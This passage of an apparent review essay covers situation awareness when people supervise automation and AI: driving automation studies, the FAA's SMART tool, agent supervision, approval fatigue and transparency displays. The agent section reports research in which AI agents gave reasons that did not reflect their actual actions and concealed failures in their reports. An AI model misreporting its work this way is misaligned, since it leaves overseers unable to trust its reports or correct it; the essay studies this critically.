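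Shin found that a second model could recover the omissions. It received the same case and the first model's report, and looked for anything critical that was missing. In 24 cases where the first model reported none of the dangers, the second caught them all. It also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that contained no second danger, although none of the three was for an acute danger. At that rate, if one report in a thousand omitted a real danger, the operator would get about 125 false alerts for each real one, and might soon stop reading them.

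### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned maritime surveillance experiment that could test some of these ideas on people. The researchers are preparing to test Cognitive Shadow, a machine-learning system that learns how experts classify cases and then advises other people. It can give its judgement first, or only when its judgement differs from the operator's. It also estimates how reliable its advice is in each situation.

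The results published so far cover only the scenarios without AI. Thirty-five people, most of them students, each completed a training session and three 12-minute scenarios in which they classified 30 vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. They had to count warning signs, such as a switched-off identification transmitter, and the signs changed during the session. About 81% of their classifications were correct, but they recognised only 60% to 75% of the suspect vessels. When they were wrong, they usually chose a less threatening category.

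Their awareness was limited. They correctly answered 59% to 67% of true-or-false questions about the three main scenarios, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and were more confident than their answers justified.

Schulze and colleagues collected the data partly to train Cognitive Shadow. If the system learns from these participants' decisions rather than from the correct answers, it may also learn to underrate threats. It would then agree with the operator about vessels they had both misjudged, and the operator would take this as confirmation.

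Advising first and correcting afterwards differ in a similar way to the versions of the flight-planning computer. An operator who has to classify a vessel before seeing the machine's answer has at least counted the warning signs. If the machine's answer then differs, the difference is evidence that something needs explaining. But classifying first takes time, and an operator with 30 vessels to watch may not have enough. A fair comparison would use the same advice, including the same mistakes, and vary only its timing.

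### Endsley's ironies of AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argues that AI worsens the problems Bainbridge described and adds new ones. Three of the paper's five ironies concern advice. The more intelligent and adaptive a system is, the harder it is to understand. The more obscure it is, the harder it is to recognise its limits and biases. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

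Machine learning is opaque, the argument goes, because it produces no readable set of rules. Even the developers may not know which features of a situation a system relies on, so operators have to build a mental model of the system from experience. These models are often wrong, and Endsley cites research in which people kept such models even after being corrected. If the system keeps learning while in use, even a correct model goes out of date.

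The flight-planning experiment shows that the problem can arise without opacity. The computer made the simple mistake of treating forecasts as certain. The pilots knew that summer storms are unpredictable, but some still accepted its route. Making an AI system easier to understand may therefore help less than Endsley suggests, if operators don't apply what they understand when they need it.

Opacity does make it harder to warn people. Layton and colleagues could have told every pilot to distrust routes that ran close to a storm. Nobody could have given such a simple warning about Shin's models, because the omissions depended on the wording of the request and on which company had made the model. But one of the most capable models was also the most likely to report the danger, so Shin's results don't support the idea that more intelligence always makes matters worse. The point about systems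 that change is also limited, because an airline or a power plant can freeze a model and announce every update, as it would with other software.

Endsley says that people anchor on a system's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, so the machine's bias adds to their own. The pilots in the third storm case did something similar when they looked for alternatives but judged them more harshly than the suggestion. However, people may respond this way to advice from any source. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors reading chest X-rays did about 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, and it made no difference whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a colleague.

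The claim about fluent communication has the least direct support. Endsley's main evidence is a 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. AI models have changed a great deal since then, and the test measured what the chatbot wrote, not what readers believed. The flight-planning computer persuaded pilots with a coloured line on a map and some fuel figures, so bad advice can be convincing without fluent language.

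The same paper contains a better argument for the claim. People judge information partly by cues such as its source, its age and whether it conflicts with anything else, and a smooth paragraph removes those cues. Shin's results make this more plausible, because a detailed and competent report on a nodule contains nothing to suggest that the model has left out a collapsed lung. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give operators the same facts with the same omissions, either as fluent prose or as a plain list with sources, and compare how many omissions they notice in each form.

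Endsley doesn't see these ironies as reasons to reject AI everywhere. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley said that a bad film recommendation hardly matters and that the problems start in high-risk work.

### SMART in Washington

In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI tool for air traffic management, called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), at three airports in the Washington area. The FAA had awarded the contract to the company Air Space Intelligence in June, as it announced in *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026).

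SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It forecasts where aircraft will be, how much traffic the airspace can handle and where congestion or bad weather may cause trouble. Its recommendations go first to officials at the FAA's command centre in Virginia, who pass them on to controllers in towers and other facilities (Klawans, 2026, *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*).

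The FAA has said that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur", as Graham (2026) reports in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*. "Conflicts" here seems to mean more than the converging aircraft that a controller's conflict detector warns about. An FAA summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says that airlines and the FAA work from different data and timetables, so clashes between their plans may not appear until flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. Before the launch, FLYING Magazine's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months ahead.

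Klawans reports that many aviation experts are wary of the tool. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Don Beyer, a member of Congress from Virginia, was sceptical too, but said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries.

Officials say that people will stay in charge of air traffic control. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, promised "a slow roll into the airspace" and said that AI would provide information to controllers. Controllers can follow SMART's recommendations or ignore them.

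That freedom is worth having, but the flight-planning experiment shows that it doesn't guarantee a good choice. The researchers told the pilots with the automatic version that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original or develop their own. Four of the ten still accepted the computer's poor route. Duffy gave a similar task, finding routes around or through weather, as an example of what AI could do for controllers.

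SMART may be less dangerous because planning hours or months ahead leaves time to notice a mistake, several people see each recommendation, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart. A bad forecast is more likely to overload a controller. Suppose a sector can handle 18 aircraft, and planners send 16 through it because the system forecasts that a gap between two storms will stay open. The gap closes, and another eight aircraft have to divert into the sector. Its controller now has 24 aircraft because someone in another building accepted the assumption that the gap would stay open. If the recommendation didn't state that assumption, the controller had no reason to watch the gap.

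The FAA's launch statement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, promises fewer delays and cancellations. Achieving these would not show how SMART affects awareness, just as the efficient routes in the second storm case did not show that pilots had checked the wind. Researchers could test awareness better by replaying recorded days of traffic to managers and controllers, with and without SMART, and including some days when the forecast was wrong. They could then ask participants what each recommendation depended on, and time how long participants took to abandon it once the weather had changed.

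## What happens when an AI system acts for the operator?

Air traffic controllers can ignore a recommendation from SMART. When an AI system carries out the task itself, the operator no longer makes each decision but has to notice when the system is doing the wrong thing and stop it, correct it or take over. Drivers of partly automated cars work this way, and so do people who give a programming job to an AI agent.

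### What a supervisor has to know

Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, divides the situation awareness (SA) people need when they work with an AI system into three kinds. Taskwork SA concerns the job itself, such as where aircraft are and which are in conflict. Agent SA concerns the AI system's state and limits. Teamwork SA concerns who is responsible for what at a given moment.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system keeps aircraft apart by sending them new speeds over a data link. Two aircraft are converging, and the link to one of them has failed. The system can't send its instruction, so it returns the conflict to the controller by adding a line to a list at the edge of the screen. The controller recognizes that the two aircraft are in conflict but leaves them alone because the system normally resolves conflicts. The controller has excellent taskwork SA but doesn't know that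 the system can't reach one of the aircraft (agent SA) or that resolving the conflict is now the controller's job (teamwork SA).

Operators used to be able to learn the division of work and then stop thinking about it. If an autopilot always holds the altitude and the pilot always handles the radio, that arrangement is part of the pilot's mental model. The National Academies point out that when tasks pass back and forth between a person and an AI system, the person has to keep track of which tasks are currently theirs, just as a pilot keeps track of traffic.

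They add that people need to know their own condition, because supervisors who realise how tired they are can hand over some of the work. An AI system may similarly need to estimate its own performance so that it can call for help in time. If that estimate is inaccurate, the supervisor can't assume that all is well just because the system hasn't called.

### When a correct mental model goes out of date

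Supervisors use their mental model of a system to decide when to watch it closely. Someone who remotely supervises a fleet of self-driving vans might learn over several months that the vans brake late for cyclists at dusk, and so pay most attention at dusk. After a software update, the vans handle cyclists well but are worse at reading temporary signs at roadworks. The supervisor, still relying on the old model, keeps watching most closely at dusk, although the vans now need closer attention at roadworks.

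The update could make the fleet less safe for a while even if it makes the vans better. Suppose the vans used to make 100 mistakes a month, and supervisors caught 90 of them because they knew where to look. The new software makes only 40 mistakes, but supervisors catch just 20, so uncaught mistakes rise from 10 to 20. Supervisors will eventually learn about the roadworks, but they have fewer mistakes to learn from, and another update may arrive first.

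According to conference slides from the National Academies (2019), developers may update a learning system every day, week or month, so training people once is not enough. The committee's later report on human-AI teams describes another way a mental model can fail, in which the software stays the same but people start using it in situations for which nobody trained it. For example, an operator who has seen the vans drive well in a dry city for a year has an accurate model of how they drive there, but that model may not hold when it first snows, even if the software hasn't changed.

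### What drivers do with their spare attention

People often automate a task to do something else, and this affects what they know about the task. Some of the best evidence comes from driving. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) compared manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, and what they called highly automated driving also steers.

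Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 out of 100 on average when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with highly automated driving. In 12 studies where drivers did tasks on an in-car display, they completed 12% more tasks with cruise control than when driving manually, and 161% more with highly automated driving. The gap between the two systems makes sense because drivers using cruise control still steer by hand, so they have to look at the road at least every three seconds or so.

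The studies of situation awareness (SA) used methods too varied for de Winter and colleagues to average the results, so they described each study separately. Three of the studies illustrate the disagreement.

| Drivers | Measure | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 9 in a simulator, one with adaptive cruise control | Score on SAGAT questions | 68% | 83% |
| 12 drivers in a real military convoy, asked to spot objects, with speed and steering automated | Objects spotted | 39% | 47% |
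| 6 drivers in a simulator, given visual side tasks, with speed and steering automated | Drivers who noticed sheep or police cars appear at the roadside | 77% | 63% |

De Winter and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what drivers did with their spare attention. Drivers with a reason to look around noticed more than manual drivers, which the researchers call "super situation awareness", while those with something else to look at noticed less. Manual drivers can be distracted too, but steering limits how long they look away. In the simulator study with side tasks, people watching a video looked at the centre of the road 62% of the time when driving manually and 40% when the car drove itself.

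This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. The direct evidence that distracted drivers notice less in a highly automated car came from only six people. De Winter and colleagues also counted reading, eating and similar activities as signs of low situation awareness, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

Two studies recorded what drivers did when the car drove itself. In a simulator study, drivers used a DVD player 32.5% of the time in a highly automated car and 2.6% of the time when driving manually. In the other study, 30 people rode in a real automated car on a test track, and eight fell asleep even though they had been told that the steering might fail and they would have to intervene.

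Whether drivers recovered from a failure depended heavily on how much warning they had. When the automation failed and sounded an alarm two seconds before a bend, none of five drivers kept the car on the road. In another experiment, inattentive drivers who had five or seven seconds' warning steered or braked in time to avoid a stationary object. Drivers also responded less often when they were surprised. In a test that required braking, 16 of 44 drivers responded the first time and 36 of 44 the second. Experiments that repeat a failure may therefore make drivers look more alert than they would be on an ordinary trip.

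### Partial automation on real roads

Most of the studies in the 2014 review took place in simulators. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies from 2012 to 2024, including a few from the 2014 review. The 41 studies had 1,482 participants in all, and 19 of them took place on real roads. The paper covers only partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road.

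Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in workload between partial automation and manual driving (standardised difference 0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). They combined drivers' ratings with reaction times and bodily measures such as heart rate, so this result conflicts less with the lower workload ratings in the 2014 review than it seems to. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated partial automation as easier, by 0.58 standard deviations. Watching an automated car closely may also be about as much work as driving manually.

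But with partial automation on, drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more at other things, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This result showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings and leave out the rest. It also held when Vasta and Biondi separated glances at the instrument panel, which a driver might make to check on the automation, from other glances away from the road.

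The evidence that drivers take up other activities is weaker. Three simulator samples showed a large increase, but the seven samples on real roads showed a small one that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Drivers on real roads may be more careful because they could crash. There were signs of publication bias here too.

Vasta and Biondi measured where drivers looked but did not measure their SA. A driver can glance away for half a second on an empty road and miss nothing, and an average shift in gaze doesn't show how many glances were long enough to reduce SA. Still, a driver who is looking elsewhere can't see a hazard appear, as happened in Tempe.

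Experience may make drivers' attention worse. One study of 32 drivers found no overall difference in side tasks when partial automation was on, but drivers who already had experience with it did more of them. But de Winter and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had owned a car with adaptive cruise control for longer were more aware of its limits. Experience could improve agent SA, because the driver learns what the system can't do, while reducing the same driver's taskwork SA, because the driver spends less time looking at the road.

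### Watching for hazards on the ground and in the air

Some supervisors watch vehicles on screens and may be responsible for more than one kind. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University on simulations of a self-driving car and a drone. The car had eight other vehicles around it, and the drone had 14 other drones around it at three different heights.

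In each trial, the car or drone moved by itself for about ten seconds. Then a tone sounded, and up to three of the surrounding vehicles or drones converged on it. Participants pressed a key when they were ready to say how many were coming, from where and in what order. They got their information from camera views on screens, from a vest that vibrated at a spot matching each hazard's direction while the screens were off, or from the screens and vest together. Everyone completed three trials in each of the six conditions.

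After every trial, participants rated their SA with SART, the self-rating questionnaire, and rated their workload separately. The table gives the averages. Demand, supply and understanding are averages per question, on a ten-point scale.

| Vehicle | Information | Overall SA | Demand | Supply | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 21.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
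| Car | Vest | 23.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Car | Both | 25.5 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Drone | Screens | 16.0 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Drone | Vest | 21.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Drone | Both | 21.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

Participants rated their situation awareness lower for the drone than for the car (p = 0.017) and their workload higher (p < 0.001). They rated their situation awareness higher when they used the vest, with or without screens, than when they used only screens. The vest did not significantly change workload. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough to keep supervisors aware of hazards.

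That conclusion is doubtful, because the SART formula subtracts the three demand ratings from the sum of the other seven. With screens alone, participants scored 5.3 points lower with the drone than with the car. Higher demand ratings lowered the score by 5.6 points and lower understanding ratings by another 2.1, while higher supply ratings raised it by 2.4. The score therefore dropped mainly because participants rated the drone task as more demanding, which doesn't show that they knew less.

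The vest's benefit has the same problem. For the drone, the vest alone scored 5.5 points higher than screens alone, and 3.3 of those points came from lower demand. Across both vehicles, understanding was not significantly better with the vest alone than with screens alone (p = 0.09), but it was better with the vest and screens together.

It is also odd that people with dark screens rated their awareness higher than people who could see. The vest pointed to each hazard, so they did not need to search. But they could not discover anything the vest left out, so their ratings could not reflect it. Wang and colleagues could have compared the participants' reports of the hazards with what happened, but their outcomes did not include the accuracy of those reports.

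The study doesn't show that automation reduced anyone's SA, because nobody controlled the vehicles by hand. It also can't isolate the effect of supervising a drone, because the drone task had more possible hazards and a third dimension, and the vest used a more complicated code for it. A tone also announced every hazard after ten seconds, which removed the hardest part of a supervisor's job, noticing a problem after hours without one.

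### Supervising AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent that repairs a company's software has only text to look at, whereas a driver can see most of what an automated car is doing through the windscreen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, lists what a supervisor would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects and the instructions it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other software and the content it produces. This record, called a trace, is dense and grows faster than people can properly review it. If several agents share the work, one may also fail to pass on information that another needs.

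Many agents therefore pause and ask for permission before certain actions. The person who answers is usually the user, who wants the job finished. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Developers call this approval fatigue.

Some of this inattention may be reasonable. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and it takes 45 seconds to check a request properly. Checking them all would take two and a half hours a day and catch one harmful request every five days, so each catch would take 12.5 hours of work. That is too much if the harm takes half an hour to undo, but worthwhile if the agent was about to delete the only copy of a customer database. By the definition of complacency, a person who skims is complacent only in the second case. But if both kinds of request appear as a similar line of code with a button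 under it, the person can't tell which ones need a proper check.

A supervisor who reads only an agent's plan can be wrong about what the agent did. The plan is tempting to rely on because it is far shorter than the trace and gives the supervisor a ready-made projection (Level 3 SA), but it describes only what the agent is supposed to do. For example, an agent might plan to delete temporary files more than 30 days old, then run a command that omits the age limit and deletes all the temporary files. A developer who read only the plan would think the newer files were still there. In a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

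The agent's later account may not correct the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or concealed failures in their reports. A supervisor who relies on the agent's description then faces the same problem as the operator whose AI assistant both diagnosed the leak and chose the evidence.

### What researchers have observed and what they infer

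Developers' complaints about supervising agents and the study of developers are both direct evidence about this kind of work. Both support the claim that people take shortcuts and find it hard to stay engaged, but we can't tell from the complaints how much the developers missed.

The position paper claims more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents reduces the awareness and skill the job requires. Much of the support for this comes from work on older automation, including Bainbridge's argument and research on the out-of-the-loop problem, or from people using AI for other purposes. For example, it cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with help differs from checking an agent's work, and brain connectivity does not measure SA.

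The inference from older automation is still reasonable. Supervisors of agents do little of the work themselves, receive poor feedback and have other things to do, and these conditions caused trouble before. But some of the older results suggest the opposite. Students, for example, understood the moving boxes better when a computer made the choices. A developer who no longer has to type every line might likewise have more time to think about how the whole program fits together. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure SA, so we can't tell from their paper which effect is larger.

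They also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, and companies treat approval as a sign of good work, training will favour agents that produce confident, simplified plans, even if no one intends it. This is a hypothesis. The paper offers evidence for some of the steps, such as people preferring AI models that agree with them, but not for the whole sequence.

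One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge results from search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while a plan is under way. This difference makes adaptation harder, but not impossible. The driving studies suggest that people adapt to automation, though not always in ways that make them safer.

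Situation awareness should be easier to study with agents than with aircraft or cars. A researcher can pause an agent halfway through a real job without endangering anyone, hide the screen, and ask the supervisor which files the agent has changed, whether it is still following the plan, what it will do next, and which checks it has left to the supervisor. The researcher can then check most of the answers against the log of the agent's actions. Comparing supervisors with people who did the same job by hand would show whether supervisors are less aware, and varying the number of approval requests would show whether fatigue is the reason.

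### Stepping in before the harm or after it

A person "in charge" of an AI system may be able to prevent a harmful action, or may only be able to stop or change the system after the action has happened. The National Academies call the second kind of control "on-the-loop." The term is confusing because, in research on automated driving, "on-the-loop" drivers are supposed to prevent crashes.

To prevent harm, a supervisor needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act. In the driving experiments, two seconds were too few and five were enough. In Wang and colleagues' drone study, hazards started about 50 metres away and approached at 15 metres a second, so they would have reached the drone in a little over three seconds. Participants could take as long as they liked to report the hazards, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could have saved the drone.

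An AI agent can delete a file in a fraction of a second, too fast for even an alert supervisor to react. A request for approval makes the agent wait so that the supervisor can intervene. Approval fatigue matters so much because this request may be the supervisor's only chance to act before the harm. If the supervisor approves a whole plan at once and then lets the agent run, they can respond to a step that departs from the plan only after it has happened.

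The National Academies give cybersecurity as an example of work in which an AI system may have to act before a person can. Suppose a system blocks 600 suspicious network connections an hour, and 2% of the blocks are mistakes. A supervisor who checks 30 blocks at random has a 45% chance of finding any of the 12 mistakes. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 10%, the same check has a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake, and will find three on average. The supervisor can therefore notice within an hour or so that the system has got worse, but can't protect any particular user from a wrong block.

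A driver has to know what the car is about to do in the next few seconds, while the cybersecurity supervisor needs to know how often the system normally makes mistakes, whether that rate has changed, and what will happen if they switch it off. Switching it off stops it from blocking legitimate activity but also lets in the attacks it was stopping. The supervisor may know little about those attacks because the system was dealing with them.

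The National Academies expect such supervisors to have low SA most of the time because they are attending to other work. That may be acceptable if the harm is small or reversible. A user who loses a connection for an hour can be reconnected, and a supervisor who reads in the log an hour later that an agent deleted a file may be able to restore it from a backup. Some of the actions that Mitchell and colleagues worry about cause serious harm that can't be undone. If an agent posts a list of customers' medical records on a public website, the supervisor can take the page down but can't undo the disclosure to people who have already read or copied it.

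## Can better displays and explanations restore awareness?

Supervisors lose awareness partly because automation hides what they would have learned by doing the work. In the example of the leaking tank, a display of the supply valve's position would have given the operator a sign of trouble 16 minutes before the water level changed. Displaying more information is therefore an obvious remedy. With an AI system, the designer can also display the system's assessment of the situation and its planned actions.

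Designers sometimes hide automation on purpose. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose larger engines made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too far. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing thought MCAS could safely run in the background, so it left the software out of the flight manual and training for the new model. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots what was pushing the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

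Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that designers should reveal everything. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from watching it work. But drivers don't have to take over from it, whereas Boeing's design depended on pilots correcting MCAS by hand if it malfunctioned.

### Showing now and explaining later

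Transparency means showing operators, while they work, what a system is doing, on what basis and with how much confidence, and what it will do next. Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for an output, usually afterwards. The National Academies treat both as parts of transparency in a broader sense, but expect them to help at different times.

Someone who supervises self-driving vans might see on a screen that a van has detected roadworks, has not determined which lane is open and will stop in four seconds. This helps the supervisor understand the current situation. An explanation that evening of why the van misread a temporary sign comes too late for that stop, but it can correct the supervisor's mental model, so that he or she watches more closely at the next roadworks. When there is time to read an explanation before deciding, as there often is in planning, it can improve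 both awareness of the current situation and the mental model.

Researchers disagree about how much information to show operators while they work. Some argue that operators' mental models will go out of date as systems learn, so operators will depend more on what the screen shows at the time. Others, including Miller in 2021, argue that people in demanding military work have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, so they should get the information in training, briefings or a review afterwards. The National Academies leave the question open.

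### A display for one recommendation

The best-known guide to what a transparent display should contain is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It applies Endsley's three levels to the information a machine displays. In this model, known as SAT, Level 1 is the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

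Suppose an AI system advises the air traffic controller whose two aircraft, A and B, are converging at right angles, 40 and 38 miles from the point where their courses cross. It recommends slowing A. A display based on the model might look like this:

| SAT level | What it tells the controller | Specimen text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing | Goal: keep A and B at least 5 miles apart. Proposal: slow A from 480 to 420 knots now. Waiting for approval. |
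| 2 | Why | With no action, they pass 1.4 miles apart in 4.9 minutes. Other traffic blocks a climb. Assumes both hold course; clearances not checked. |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | They pass 5.1 miles apart in 5.2 minutes if A slows at once, or 4.7 miles apart if A slows 30 seconds late. |

With Level 1 alone, the controller can only accept or reject the proposal. Level 2 helps a controller who knows that B's pilot has clearance to turn, because it shows that the system has ignored the turn. Level 3 shows that the aircraft will pass less than 5 miles apart if A starts slowing more than about six seconds late, and relaying the instruction could easily take longer than that. The controller should reject the proposal.

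Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information. An operator in a hurry may need only Levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its expected outcome. In the example, these would be enough for the controller to reject the proposal, but not to learn that the system had ignored the turn.

Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to make people trust a system more. If a display shows that the system is unreliable, people should trust it less. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often people accept good recommendations and how often they reject bad ones, because a display that only made people more trusting would lead them to accept more good recommendations but also reject fewer bad ones.

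### Decisions improve more clearly than awareness

In an experiment that Mercado and colleagues published in 2016, students reviewed plans that a simulated agent suggested for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. The National Academies report that when the display added the agent's reasoning to the basic plan, correct use of the agent rose by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Adding the agent's projections and their uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. As in the example of the two aircraft, knowing where a plan was weak mostly helped people reject it. The students did not take longer or report more workload.

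*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, describes a repeat of the experiment, this time with uncertainty presented separately from the other projections. Students again did best with the fullest display, though they took longer to decide.

Neither experiment reported a measure of situation awareness (SA), as Skraaning and colleagues point out. The model's best results are therefore about decisions, and we can't tell whether the students decided better because they were more aware.

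Another Army experiment did measure SA, in participants who watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for their squad. Each person used four displays. The second added the robot's main reason for acting, the third also showed its predictions, and the fourth also showed its uncertainty. Adding the predictions improved comprehension (Level 2 SA) and projection (Level 3 SA), but adding the uncertainty brought no further gain. Perception (Level 1 SA) did not change. The effects were small, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% or 7% of the variation in scores. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier test with the same kind of robot, which found no significant differences in SA.

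The improvement was in agent SA, because the questions were about the robot. People may only have repeated what they had just seen on the screen.

People also made better decisions in later experiments on managing unmanned vehicles. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a fuller display made people faster and more accurate, and lowered their reported workload. However, telling them whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy. This seems to conflict with the Army's results on uncertainty, possibly because operators can't tell from a general label which assumption is doubtful, but can from "4.7 miles apart if A slows 30 seconds late".

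Attempts to make these displays more effective have failed so far. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received a message telling them to slow down and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate, but it did not make them more accurate. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), letting people choose how much information to see did not improve accuracy over giving everyone the same display.

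### What the reviews add

According to the National Academies, Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2022 and found significant support for the idea that transparency reduces out-of-the-loop problems. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, found in a search of more than 20 years of research, that compared more and less transparent displays in safety-critical work. The results of these experiments depended on what people had to do.

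| Participants' job | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a system's proposals | 6 | Mostly better at telling good proposals from bad; only one study measured SA, with mixed results |
| Supervise a system and intervene | 5 | Mostly better performance, and SA better or unchanged, with one clear exception |
| Only watch a system | 6 | Unclear; the one study that measured SA, workload and performance found no differences |

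Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and each comparison found either an improvement or no effect. Only two studies found that transparency increased workload. These results are encouraging, but many studies reported their statistics too poorly for van de Merwe and colleagues to average the effects. A study too small to detect a difference therefore counts as finding no effect. Twelve of the studies also used students or other people without expertise in the task, and some were very small.

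Evidence from experts has grown a little since then. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a vessel away from collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected SA and task performance but not workload, and concludes that supervisors should be able to see an autonomous system's reasoning.

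Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, who studied transparency for a doctorate at the University of Toronto, is more sceptical. Rajabiyazdi's 2023 presentation, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, identified 46 experiments and found "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". One of the analyses pooled ten comparable studies of task performance. Rajabiyazdi explains in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that this analysis does not show that transparency improves performance on average.

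An average of ten dissimilar studies is imprecise, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of transparency. Twelve of the 46 experiments measured SA, but Rajabiyazdi had not yet analysed those results, so whether transparency improves awareness remains open. The more favourable pooled result in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* is more precise because it combines one research group's own experiments on the same kind of task, but for the same reason it tells us less about other work.

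Part of the disagreement comes from the word "transparency", which covers very different displays. Skraaning and colleagues found that even designers who followed the SAT model put the same kind of information at different levels. If one display lists a hazard under the system's current state and another lists it under reasoning, adding "Level 2" means something different in each experiment. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that nobody has validated the model, and describe its results for SA as sparse and weak. The experiments still support some of the displays, but a designer can't assume that a display will work because it has three levels.

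### When more information gets in the way

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), the clear exception in the table, reports three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear simulator. The first two concerned automatic devices that control or protect individual parts of a plant. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected, and some versions also announced it aloud.

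Crews with these displays responded faster, detected more problems and found the work less complex. They rated their SA higher only in the second experiment, when the announcements said what had failed and why. These were self-ratings, so they may partly reflect greater confidence.

In the third experiment, an automated system started up the whole plant while the crew watched. Researchers later searched the records of this experiment, run at Halden in 2009, for crews losing track of events. Some crews had two extra screens showing what the system had done, was doing and would do next. The screens did not improve situation awareness or reduce workload, and crews with them detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

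Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that transparency works for automation that acts like an agent. But the experiments also differed in where the information appeared. In the first two, much of it was beside the equipment operators were already watching, while in the third it was on separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that those screens drew attention away from the plant. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same information about a plant-wide agent on the main displays for some crews and on separate screens for others.

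Competition for attention could also explain a recent result with pilots. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators perform several simplified flight tasks at once. An automated system took over part of the work when it estimated that their workload called for it. In half the sessions, the display showed the automation's state and reasons. Showing this information increased workload (p = 0.002) and worsened comprehension and projection (p = 0.005).

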